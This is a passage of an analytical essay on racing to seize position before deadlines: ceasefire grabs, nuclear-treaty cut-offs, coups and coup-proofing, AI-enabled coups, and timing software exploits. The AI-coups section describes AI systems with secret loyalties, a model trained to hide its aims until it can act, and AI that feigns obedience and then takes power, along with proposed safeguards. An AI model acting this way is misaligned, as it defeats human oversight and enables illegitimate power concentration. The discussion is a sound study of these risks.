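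Israel had been trying to encircle the Third Army for days, so the ceasefire did not create that goal. It is unclear who fired first on the night of October 22, though Israel maintained that the Egyptians had. But the exchanges that followed were about position. The Israeli cables in Jackson and Trachtenberg's *New Israeli Documents on the 1973 War* record Kissinger telling Israel's ambassador on October 23 that he wanted Israel's position in the field to improve as much as possible. When the Security Council called on both armies to return to their earlier positions, he suggested that Israel withdraw 200 or 300 yards and say that nobody could know where the rest of the line had run. He added that 25,000 Egyptians would soon be without water or supplies, which would give Israel the upper hand.

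That suggestion points to a weakness of freezes by agreement. Neither superpower had observers on the ground when the first ceasefire began, and the Israelis had kept the location of their forces secret. With no record of the line, an army could cross it and then dispute where it had been. The most valuable gain of the war's last week therefore came after the freeze was supposed to start.

It was also dangerous. Brezhnev suspected a secret deal and threatened on October 24 to act alone, and the United States put its nuclear forces on a higher alert. Jackson and Trachtenberg (2021) argue in *A Self-Inflicted Wound* that Kissinger had essentially reneged on his agreement with the Soviets. Israel also could not use its position fully. Washington made it let food and other nonmilitary supplies through to the trapped army, and in January 1974 Israel agreed to withdraw from the west bank of the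 canal. The encirclement gave Israel some bargaining leverage for about three months.

### Bosnia, autumn 1995

For most of the war in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces held about 70 percent of the country. Outside powers had proposed a peace that would leave the Serbs 49 percent and give 51 percent to a federation of Bosnian Muslims and Croats. On September 8, 1995, while NATO was bombing Bosnian Serb forces, the foreign ministers of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia accepted that ratio in Geneva as a basis for talks.

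Within a week the Croatian and Bosnian armies were advancing fast through the west of the country. In *Fighting for Tudjman's Menu*, an article for the Belgrade magazine Vreme, Kusovac (1995) described them as drawing the new western borders of Serb territory. The American negotiator Richard Holbrooke encouraged Croatia's president, Franjo Tudjman, to take more towns before the fighting stopped, reasoning that it would be easier to keep captured territory than to get the Serbs to give it up in negotiations.

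Holbrooke's team did not want the offensive to take Banja Luka, the largest Serb-held city. They feared that capturing it would wreck the peace initiative, and they thought any settlement would have to give it back because it had a Serb majority. On September 17 some of the team visited Croatia's defense minister, who showed them on a map how close his troops were to the city, and they told him to stop. He reluctantly promised to, but the Americans had to repeat the demand several times before the advance halted, according to Transitions Online.

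The warring sides agreed on October 5 to a ceasefire that would begin five days later. It began on October 12, and in the final days before it took effect the attackers captured two more towns, Sanski Most and Mrkonjić Grad. By then the Serbs held roughly half the country. The American Foreign Service Association's *The Dayton Peace Accords at 30* recounts that the talks opened in Dayton, Ohio, on November 1 and took three weeks. They produced the planned division, and Responsible Statecraft gives the final shares as 51 and 49 percent.

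It is hard to say how much of this fighting the approaching settlement caused. The bombing had damaged Serb transport and communications, so the Croats and Bosnians had a good opportunity to attack whether or not a settlement was near. The last two towns fit the pattern of a late grab better than the September advances do. Bosnia also shows the effect of an agreed ratio. Ground beyond 51 percent was likely to be given back, so the reward for further conquest shrank as the map approached the formula. But the ratio did not settle which towns each side would get, and fighting over those continued.

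### Violence before ceasefires in general

Three wars chosen for their dramatic endings cannot show how common such rushes are. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader set of cases, with 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020.

Williams, Hermansen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research*, combined these records with weekly counts of battle deaths in 170 countries through 2018. They assumed that each country is in one of three conditions each week (no violence, stable violence or intensified violence) and used the death counts to estimate which condition it was in and how likely it was to move to another the next week. They chose this method because comparing average deaths before and after ceasefires works poorly,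 as the result depends on how many weeks are included. They then tested whether the chances of moving between conditions were different in the two weeks before a ceasefire.

In these data, violence rose before some ceasefires but far from all. The estimates imply that an otherwise average country was about five times as likely to go from stable to intensified violence in a given week before a ceasefire, although the chance was still only a little over 1 percent. Violence that was already intense became less likely to stop outright, and one week's deaths tended to carry over more strongly into the next. Where violence stayed at the stable level, there was no clear change in this carry-over.

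Williams and colleagues suggest that the parties fight harder to be in the strongest position when the violence stops. But causation may also run the other way, because a burst of killing makes a ceasefire more attractive. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, since deaths do not show who was trying to take ground. The study also left out ceasefires meant to end a conflict for good, which are the ones most like a freeze. A better test would compare ceasefires that fix a line with ceasefires that do not. If the rush for position is the cause, the rise in deaths should be larger when the ceasefire fixes a line.

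### A cut-off date that had already passed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also fixed a distribution of power as of a particular date, in this case one that had passed eighteen months before states could sign. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested a device in October 1964. Any other state could join only by promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

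If the negotiators had instead chosen January 1, 1970, a government a year or two from a bomb would have had a strong reason to hurry, since a single test before the deadline, but not after it, would have brought permanent recognition. The date they chose had already passed, so latecomers had no reason to hurry. In the model's terms, their chance of winning recognized status fell to zero, however strong they were and however much the status was worth.

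A past cut-off date works only if states do not see it coming. Negotiations on the treaty were under way by 1965, and a government that guessed there would be a cut-off could have rushed to test before one was announced. None did so successfully, perhaps because a bomb takes years to build. A past date also removes only the reward of recognition, and states may still want a bomb for other reasons. India, Pakistan and North Korea later tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have built them without an acknowledged test.

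India had the most obvious complaint. It had a serious nuclear program by the mid-1960s but had not tested. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a little over two years before the cut-off. India refused to sign and has never joined. Its governments have objected that the treaty permanently divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and that it puts strict controls on the second group while the first need only negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

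In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. In 1998 it tested again and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, and the Security Council responded that India could not have that status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested partly because it resented the treaty, and partly because of domestic politics, China's arsenal and, later, Pakistan's. Because India had never joined the treaty, it broke no promise under it by testing, and it could defend its position more easily to its own public by calling the treaty discriminatory. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their restrictions on trade with states outside the treaty, which gave it some of the benefits of being recognized as a nuclear-weapon state without the formal status.

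From India's point of view, the cut-off rewarded the states that had moved early and penalized one that had held back. Setting a cut-off date in the past may be one way to make waiting safer, but a government that has once seen restraint go unrewarded may move on the next important technology before negotiations begin.

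## Coups: acting before a ruler becomes impossible to remove

The people around a dictator can face the same choice as a state whose rival is building a bomb. They may be able to remove him now but not later. They also face the same commitment problem, which Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* treats as the basic condition of dictatorship. No independent authority can hold the ruler and his allies to an agreement, and either side can always resort to violence.

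Those allies are usually a greater danger to a dictator than crowds are. Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could determine the cause for 303 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. People inside the regime removed the other 205, more than two-thirds of the total. Svolik calls these 205 removals coups, whether or not soldiers led them.

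### How a ruler outgrows his allies

Svolik first set out his model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). In the model, a ruler takes office as the first among equals. He can try to take more power at his allies' expense, for example by putting his own people in charge of the police, and only the threat of a coup deters him. His allies do not see everything he does and cannot be sure that a coup would succeed, so they let some of his power grabs pass. Each one weakens them, and after enough of them they can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik calls a ruler a contested autocrat while his allies can still remove him, and an established autocrat once they no longer can.

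Suppose a ruler's first grab for more power carries a 50 percent risk of losing office, and the risk falls to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent for the next four grabs and then to zero. Of every 100 rulers who keep trying, 50 would fall at the first attempt, 20 at the second and fewer than two at the fifth. About 15 would survive all five and become established. This is lock-in escape velocity within a single regime. Svolik likewise expects personal autocracy to be rare but to emerge in all kinds of dictatorships.

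The model predicts that most coups will happen while a ruler's power is still contested. Rulers who survive that stage should stay in power for a long time and leave for reasons that have little to do with their allies. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign invasion, Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising, Stalin died after a stroke, and Fidel Castro retired after about half a century in power.

However, a falling risk of coups over time is weak evidence for the model, because the risk would also fall if no ruler ever gained any power. Weak rulers would fall early, leaving those who had been strong from the start. Histories that follow one ruler are more convincing. Svolik cites historians who distinguish between Stalin before and after his purges, and between Mao before 1958, when he listened to interests within the system, and Mao later, when he overrode them.

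An established ruler may still be vulnerable to assassination, since a lone assassin does not need to recruit the army. According to PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, a summary of research on autocracies from 1946 to 2010, elites turn from coups to assassination as a ruler concentrates power.

Allies may also hesitate because they fear each other. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group of insiders can expel the rest if it has more power than they do, and nobody can promise to stop there. Suppose four insiders have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest might offer to join two of the others against the third, but he would then be stronger than both partners together and could expel them next. So the three weaker insiders, with a combined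 power of 12, expel him instead. They stop there because if they expelled one more, the stronger of the last two would expel the other. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the Soviet leadership's elimination of Lavrentiy Beria after Stalin's death. If the strongest insider had power of 13, he could have expelled all three, so an insider can be in great danger shortly before he becomes safe.

Better information could make power-sharing last longer. Svolik argues that committees with fixed rules and regular meetings help allies detect a power grab early and keep them from launching a coup over a mistaken suspicion. His example is the Chinese leadership since Jiang Zemin. Boix and Svolik (2009) similarly argue that parties, councils and legislatures can stabilize dictatorships. But allies who can see a power grab do not necessarily stop it. After Svolik's book appeared, Xi Jinping gathered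 much more power while the party's committees went on meeting, and in 2018 China openly abolished presidential term limits.

### Why rulers purge when they feel safe

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that secrecy doesn't adequately explain why allies tolerate purges, since rulers often purge rivals openly. Saddam Hussein announced the names of officers he suspected, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting. Sudduth argues that allies sometimes tolerate an open purge because they are too weak to resist at that moment and expect to recover.

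Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success this year and, without a purge, a 50 percent chance next year. The ruler can purge enough officers to bring next year's chance down to 20 percent. The officers then gain nothing by rebelling now, so they wait. A larger purge would leave them weaker next year than they are today, so they would rebel at once. Now suppose their chance is 50 percent this year and will fall to 20 percent next year whatever the ruler does. In Sudduth's model, they rebel even if he leaves them alone, because their strength is temporary.

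If Sudduth is right, rulers purge when the danger of a coup is unusually low, to prepare for a time when it will be higher. This is contrary to the common view that they purge when they most fear a coup.

Sudduth tested this on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges of people with access to armed force. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years in office that the data cover. One good time to purge was just after taking power in a coup, because a successful coup shows that many armed people support the new ruler, which discourages others from attempting one. Rulers who took power this way had an unusually low risk of falling to another coup in their first two or three years, and purged significantly more than other rulers in their first five or so. Their targets included officers who had helped put them in power.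 Rulers who took office in other ways faced their highest risk at the start, when they purged least. Across both groups, rulers were more likely to purge, and to target senior officers, when the estimated risk of a coup was low for their country.

These results fit only part of Svolik's account. For rulers who took power in a coup, the danger rises after the first years instead of falling steadily, while other rulers do face the most danger in their early years. Sudduth also had to judge from press reports whether a ruler dismissed an officer for political reasons or for incompetence, so some errors are likely.

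Several rulers misjudged when to move against powerful officers. In 1971 Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief and took control within 17 hours. Gaafar Nimeiry was more successful in Sudan. A few months after his own 1969 coup, he removed three officers who had helped him win power. One later tried to overthrow him, but too few others joined in.

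### What happens when a ruler creates a second army

A ruler can counterbalance the army instead of purging it, by creating separate armed forces that could fight it, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarized police force. Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes so that his own forces cannot remove him.

The most detailed evidence comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who described her research in Duck of Minerva's interview *6+1 Questions* (2021). She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She noted who supervised each force, how it was armed and where it was stationed, to identify those that could resist the army. Many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which makes it hard to tell whether the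 extra forces helped.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combined these statistics with studies of sixteen coup attempts. Counterbalancing made attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to disband them. Counterbalancing also made it harder for plotters to coordinate between separate forces, but this mattered less. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of the book that grew out of this research.

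But De Bruin did not find that rulers who counterbalanced the army with other forces faced fewer coup attempts. When a ruler created a new force, the odds of an attempt rose in the following year. A transitional window would produce this pattern, since a new force needs time to recruit and train, and until then the army can still win. Another possible explanation is that the army resents losing money and status to its new rival.

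The type of force seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge reports that coup attempts became more likely after rulers created new militias or intelligence services, but that there was no clear increase after they created presidential guards or militarized police. This pattern is hard to explain as purely a race to act before the ruler is safe, because a presidential guard protects him most directly. De Bruin also compared four countries in the 1960s and early 1970s. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived. Mali's ruler created a militia, Ghana's ruler created a presidential guard, and both fell to coups. Ghana does not fit the statistical pattern, but one case is not enough to overturn it.

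Cause and effect may also run the other way. A ruler who senses a coup coming may hurry to create a guard, and the coup may then happen for the reasons he already feared. De Bruin acknowledges she cannot rule this out. Sudduth predicts that rulers act when danger is low, which makes this explanation less plausible, but Sudduth studied purges, not the creation of new forces. A separate question, raised in a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is how much the result on coup success depends on how De Bruin measured counterbalancing.

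Another drawback of counterbalancing, De Bruin finds, is that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war if a second armed force exists to resist it. She contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the 1965 one, which escalated into war.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The attempt had collapsed by the next day. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States and a former ally of Erdoğan. Gülen denied involvement.

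A common explanation for the timing is that the plotters expected to lose their posts. Turkey's Supreme Military Council, which decides on officers' promotions and retirements, was due to meet in early August. Turkish media had predicted it would force out officers with suspected ties to Gülen.

Such an expectation can have a large effect. Suppose an officer values his position at 10, a place in a new regime at 15, dismissal at 0, and prison, the penalty for a failed coup, at −10. If he expects to keep his job, a coup is worth joining only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of success. If he is sure he will be dismissed, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If he also sees a 50 percent chance that prosecutors will imprison him after his dismissal, it falls to 20 percent. He may therefore join a plot he would have rejected a few months earlier, even though it is no more likely to succeed.

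Some facts support this explanation. The government had been removing suspected Gülen supporters from the police and courts since a corruption investigation in December 2013, so officers had reason to expect they would be next. Within a day of the coup attempt, the authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, which suggests they already had lists. The plotters also went ahead with little support in the high command, as they might have if they expected no better opportunity.

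Other facts make it less certain. The council met every summer, so any coup in July would have come shortly before a meeting. Its meetings in 2014 and 2015, after the purge of other institutions had begun, did not provoke a coup. The lists of judges do not show what army officers knew about their own futures. Much of the evidence about motives comes from trials held under a government that wanted to prove Gülen's guilt, and some defendants said the police had mistreated them to obtain confessions. Many of the soldiers who took part said they thought they were on an exercise or responding to terrorism.

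Expected dismissals plausibly explain why the plotters acted that summer, but the choice of evening seems to have had a different cause. By most accounts, they had planned to begin in the early hours of July 16 but moved sooner after an informant alerted the intelligence service. Rushing probably hurt them, because they closed bridges and sent out tanks while most of the country was still awake.

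The outcome partly fits De Bruin's findings. Police special forces fought the plotters, but so did loyal army units, and civilians filled the streets, so the police were not solely responsible for the coup's failure. Soldiers sent to seize Erdoğan reached his hotel after he had left, which may have been decisive. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader made success significantly more likely.

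Erdoğan then purged the military and public service, arrested political opponents and closed media organizations. Sudduth suggests that a failed coup, like a successful one, can leave a ruler's opponents temporarily weak. The plotters may have acted because they feared a purge, but their failure gave Erdoğan an opportunity to carry out a much larger one.

### Forces that do not need soldiers

In all these cases, the ruler and his challengers needed people who would follow orders. When Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, used force against crowds in December 1989, protests spread across the country and the army refused to keep fighting the population. Three days later he was under arrest. Elected leaders who try to keep power unlawfully also need help. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* cites reports that US pressure persuaded Brazil's generals not to support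 Jair Bolsonaro's attempts to stay in office in 2022.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if leaders no longer needed such people. Their April 2025 report for Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, is about AI that exceeds the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development, and can also control robots that replace soldiers. They said such systems would be far more capable than the AI of the time.

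A human workforce limits a leader because its members can refuse, resign or tell others what is happening, so the leader has to win and keep their loyalty. AI systems could do the same work while obeying only one person. After taking power, that person could also replace the allies who had helped, which would end the bargaining that Svolik describes. In Acemoglu's example, the ruler would have more power than everyone else combined and would not need a coalition. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the danger could begin long before a whole army was automated.

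One risk is singular loyalty, where the AI systems in an army, government or company openly put one leader's orders first. This could happen without any plan for a coup. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the army and can ask for obedient systems on that basis. Designers might tell a system to follow both the law and its commander without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Rivalry with other states could also lead an army to deploy such systems before anyone had settled that question.

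An AI system has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve an institution but serves somebody else. Forethought considers leaders of AI companies the most likely source, because they control how systems are made. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually into government and military systems. Researchers have already trained a model to conceal its aims until it has a chance to act on them. In 2025, however, Forethought believed that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and that it would be hard to build into a prominent system without colleagues noticing.

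Exclusive access means that a few people can use much more capable systems than everyone else. Rising costs or a government decision to merge projects could reduce the number of leading developers. Executives could also restrict their company's strongest models on security grounds while still using them themselves. Many groups with similar systems could check each other, but a single group with exclusive access would have better advice on strategy and persuasion than the people trying to restrain it.

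The risks can also reinforce each other. A company head whose AI workforce obeys only him could have it build a secret loyalty into other systems, and auditors with weaker tools might not find it.

### Two windows

Officers and ministers can still remove a ruler before AI-run forces protect him. If they think a coup has a 30 percent chance of succeeding now and will have almost none in three years, they resemble the temporarily strong elites in Sudduth's model, who rebel at once. De Bruin's finding about new security forces is the closest historical evidence that such a window tempts challengers. The pressure to act early may be stronger than that finding suggests, because plotters can try to win over a human guard later but may have no way to win over a machine. It may also be weaker if the ruler automates one unit at a time, which gives his officers no obvious moment to act, as when the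 ruler in Svolik's model makes a series of small power grabs.

A second window for seizing power is open to the incumbent, or the head of an AI company, until laws and technical safeguards stop anyone from using AI-run forces for personal ends. For an incumbent, these forces could raise both the chance of success and how long a victory lasts. In the earlier model, suppose a leader holds 0.4 of the prize and an attempt costs 1. If he depends on reluctant generals and has a 30 percent chance of taking everything, he should not try, however long his winnings would last. If loyal machines raise his chance to 70 percent, the expected gain is about 1.25 at the old 20 percent risk of later loss and 5.0 if that risk falls to 1 percent. Even without AI, power seems to last longer when leaders expand it from inside the government than when they take it from outside. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*,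 a thesis with data from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders who came to power through coups had shorter tenures than leaders who extended their power while in office.

The head of an AI company starts with much less political power than a president, so they would gain more from a successful coup. But they may already have great wealth and influence to lose, and they have no legal authority to command soldiers. Secret loyalty would matter more to them than to a president, who can ask for obedience openly.

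It matters whether reliable safeguards or automated forces arrive first. If the safeguards do, officers have less reason to rebel, because the new forces will not make the ruler personally impossible to remove. If the forces do, the ruler is tempted to entrench himself and his officers are tempted to remove him before he can. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to automate faster, which gives his officers reason to hurry. Announcing safeguards years before they take effect could also give an incumbent a deadline for entrenching himself, much as a known ceasefire date gives an army a deadline for taking ground.

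### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought recommends guarding against singular loyalty by training AI systems to follow the law and dividing control of military systems so that no one person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto. To guard against secret loyalty, it recommends that independent auditors examine models, their training data and the code that produced them, and that armies use several independent suppliers. Security rules would have to apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. To prevent exclusive access, developers would disclose what their systems can do and share strong capabilities with auditors, legislators and other parts of government. Forethought also advises governments not to merge AI development into one national project unless they need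 to do so to reduce other dangers.

Developers have adopted some rules of this kind. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, under which they should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. A company's rule is also easier to change than a law.

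Public rules have mostly addressed problems other than coups. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons. This may prevent accidents, but it gives less protection if the commander is attempting the coup. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

Teaching an AI system to follow the law is also hard, because in a constitutional crisis branches of government may disagree about who holds lawful authority, and the system may lack the information to judge. Generals may not want weapons that can refuse an order. Forethought admits that it does not know which rules would work best, and that strict rules could make systems less useful, which would give leaders an excuse to remove the rules.

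A determined ruler might remove the safeguards anyway, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so a modest obstacle could prevent many attempts. The thesis on leadership transitions partly supports this, finding that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. De Bruin, however, found that counterbalancing lowered the chance of success without reducing the number of attempts.

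Another objection is that AI would change whom a ruler depends on without ending the dependence. Someone has to build, repair and update the machines, and those engineers could gain the power to remove him. This argument is strong as long as people do that work, but it weakens if AI takes over its own development and maintenance, which is why Forethought worries so much about automation inside AI companies. The ruler would also have to trust the AI systems themselves. If they only appeared obedient, they might help him take power and then take it from him. This risk would give a ruler good reason to hesitate, but it would not deter one who failed to recognize it.

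History also provides little direct evidence about coups in established democracies, where Forethought thinks AI could make them possible. De Bruin's book concerns countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing those soldiers would remove that protection. But legislators, courts and voters would have years to object while it happened, unless they let the army move faster because of a crisis.

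## Software flaws: using access before it is patched away

AI-run armies don't exist yet, but computer security may already be shifting toward stronger defense. Spies and criminals often break into systems through software flaws. A flaw stays useful to them until the software's maker learns of it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. In 2026 AI systems began finding flaws much faster than people had, so anyone with secret access to a rival's system has more reason to expect to lose it.

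Better defenses would take away intruders' access to a network, which is different from rule. A spy agency inside a ministry's network does not govern the ministry, and several rival agencies may be in the same network without knowing about each other. A state that annexes a province just before a freeze can also keep it behind the new defenses, whereas an intruder usually loses access when the owner repairs the flaw. Intruders therefore have an incentive to use their access before it expires. Some of the gains can last, because an intruder keeps any designs it has stolen (which makes AI projects attractive targets) and can use one flaw to set up another way in.

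### When to use a secret way in

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled this choice. The holder of a secret means of access knows how much is at stake today but only the odds of what will be at stake later. Using the access now may reveal it. Keeping it for a more important occasion risks losing it to a patch in the meantime. Two probabilities describe the access:

- **Stealth (S)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
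- **Persistence (P)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it.

If V is what working access is worth and δ is the discount factor, using it brings today's stakes plus δSV, while keeping it brings δPV. The holder should therefore use it when today's stakes exceed δ(P − S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk. V itself depends on how high the holder sets the bar:

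V = qG / [1 − δP + qδ(P − S)],

where q is the chance that the stakes in a given year reach the bar and G is their average when they do.

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, δ is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 1, the access is worth up to 7.69. Using it lowers its expected future value by 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so the holder should wait for a roll of at least 4. If persistence is 0.4, the access is worth up to 4.27 and using it lowers its expected future value by about 0.8, so the holder should use it on any roll.

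| Persistence | Value if used on any roll | Value if kept for a 4 or higher | Lowest roll worth using it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.69 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 4.79 | 4.20 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4.27 | 3.42 | 1 |

The published model has no end date, but the same reasoning can include one. Suppose persistence is 1 until a known date, when a complete rewrite of the target's software will end all access. Well before that date, the holder should still wait for a 4. A 3 is enough when four years remain after the current one, a 2 when one year remains after it, and any roll in the final year. The armies in Korea showed the same bunching near a deadline.

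Better defenses can also delay use. Faster patching lowers persistence, which makes the holder less patient, but better monitoring lowers stealth, which makes the holder more patient. With persistence at 0.8, the holder should use the access on any roll if stealth is 0.7, but wait for a 3 if stealth is 0.1. A target that gets better at detecting intruders may therefore face fewer intrusions until something important is at stake.

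Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about a fifth of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on several secret flaws at once, any of which might have been patched, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers took great care to make it stealthy, and it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's program would be worth much less once Iran could build a bomb. All three conditions favor immediate use. The delay was probably about six months.

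Their counterexample comes from the trade in rare earths. In 2010 China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped selling them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importers then invested in other sources so that China could not do this again. China could use this leverage only once, and it did so in a minor dispute, when the leverage would probably have lasted for years.

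These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what had happened when they judged stealth and persistence. According to a critical University of Kent blog post, using the model requires guessing some quantities and measuring others that nobody can measure. That is a good reason to distrust any exact threshold, but the direction of each effect does not depend on precise numbers.

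### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user asked it to. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's previous best model had turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have a working one the next morning.

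Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to a group of partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and repair flaws before other developers had equally capable models. In October it opened a wider program with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

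Carlini and colleagues expect defense to dominate in the long run but write that "the transitional period will be fraught". Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Announcing an expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic said it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders". Anthropic sells the models that would produce this advantage, so its optimism deserves some caution. But attackers who believe that defenders will gain a lasting advantage have a reason to hurry, whether or not the prediction is right.

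Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, estimated the head start by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. If competitors kept to the earlier trend, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November.

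Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much additional searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better assessment of which flaws were serious, which save defenders time.

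Glasswing's launch partners were all based in the United States. Anthropic also presented the model as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, so a rival government might fear the kind of one-sided protection that made South attack in the earlier example. But much of the protection also reaches rivals, because a patch to Linux or a web browser protects anyone who installs it, including a ministry in Moscow or Beijing.

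Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Carlini and colleagues say this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that AI now does it much faster and more cheaply. Each published patch therefore opens a short transitional window, which closes only when the slowest users update.

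### Twice as many flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. Another tracker had recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Only 442 of the published flaws were credited to Anthropic, so Glasswing accounted for a small part of the increase.

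In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws Mythos Preview had found, because professional reviewers check the most serious ones before Anthropic reports them, which takes time. By late May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found 1,587 to be real. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

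According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published flaws, a share that has hardly changed. At that share, doubling the number of published flaws doubles the number exploited, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Other counts show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research unit of the network company Cisco found a 105 percent rise in published flaws in a year and a 37 percent rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

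Attackers are using more flaws than before, but the number has not grown faster than the supply of flaws. A rush to use secret access before defenders found it would show more clearly as a rise in attacks using flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. Google's researchers attribute the increase to fast, targeted use of high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new secret ones. Attackers are hurrying mainly to reach systems whose owners are slow to update after a patch comes out.

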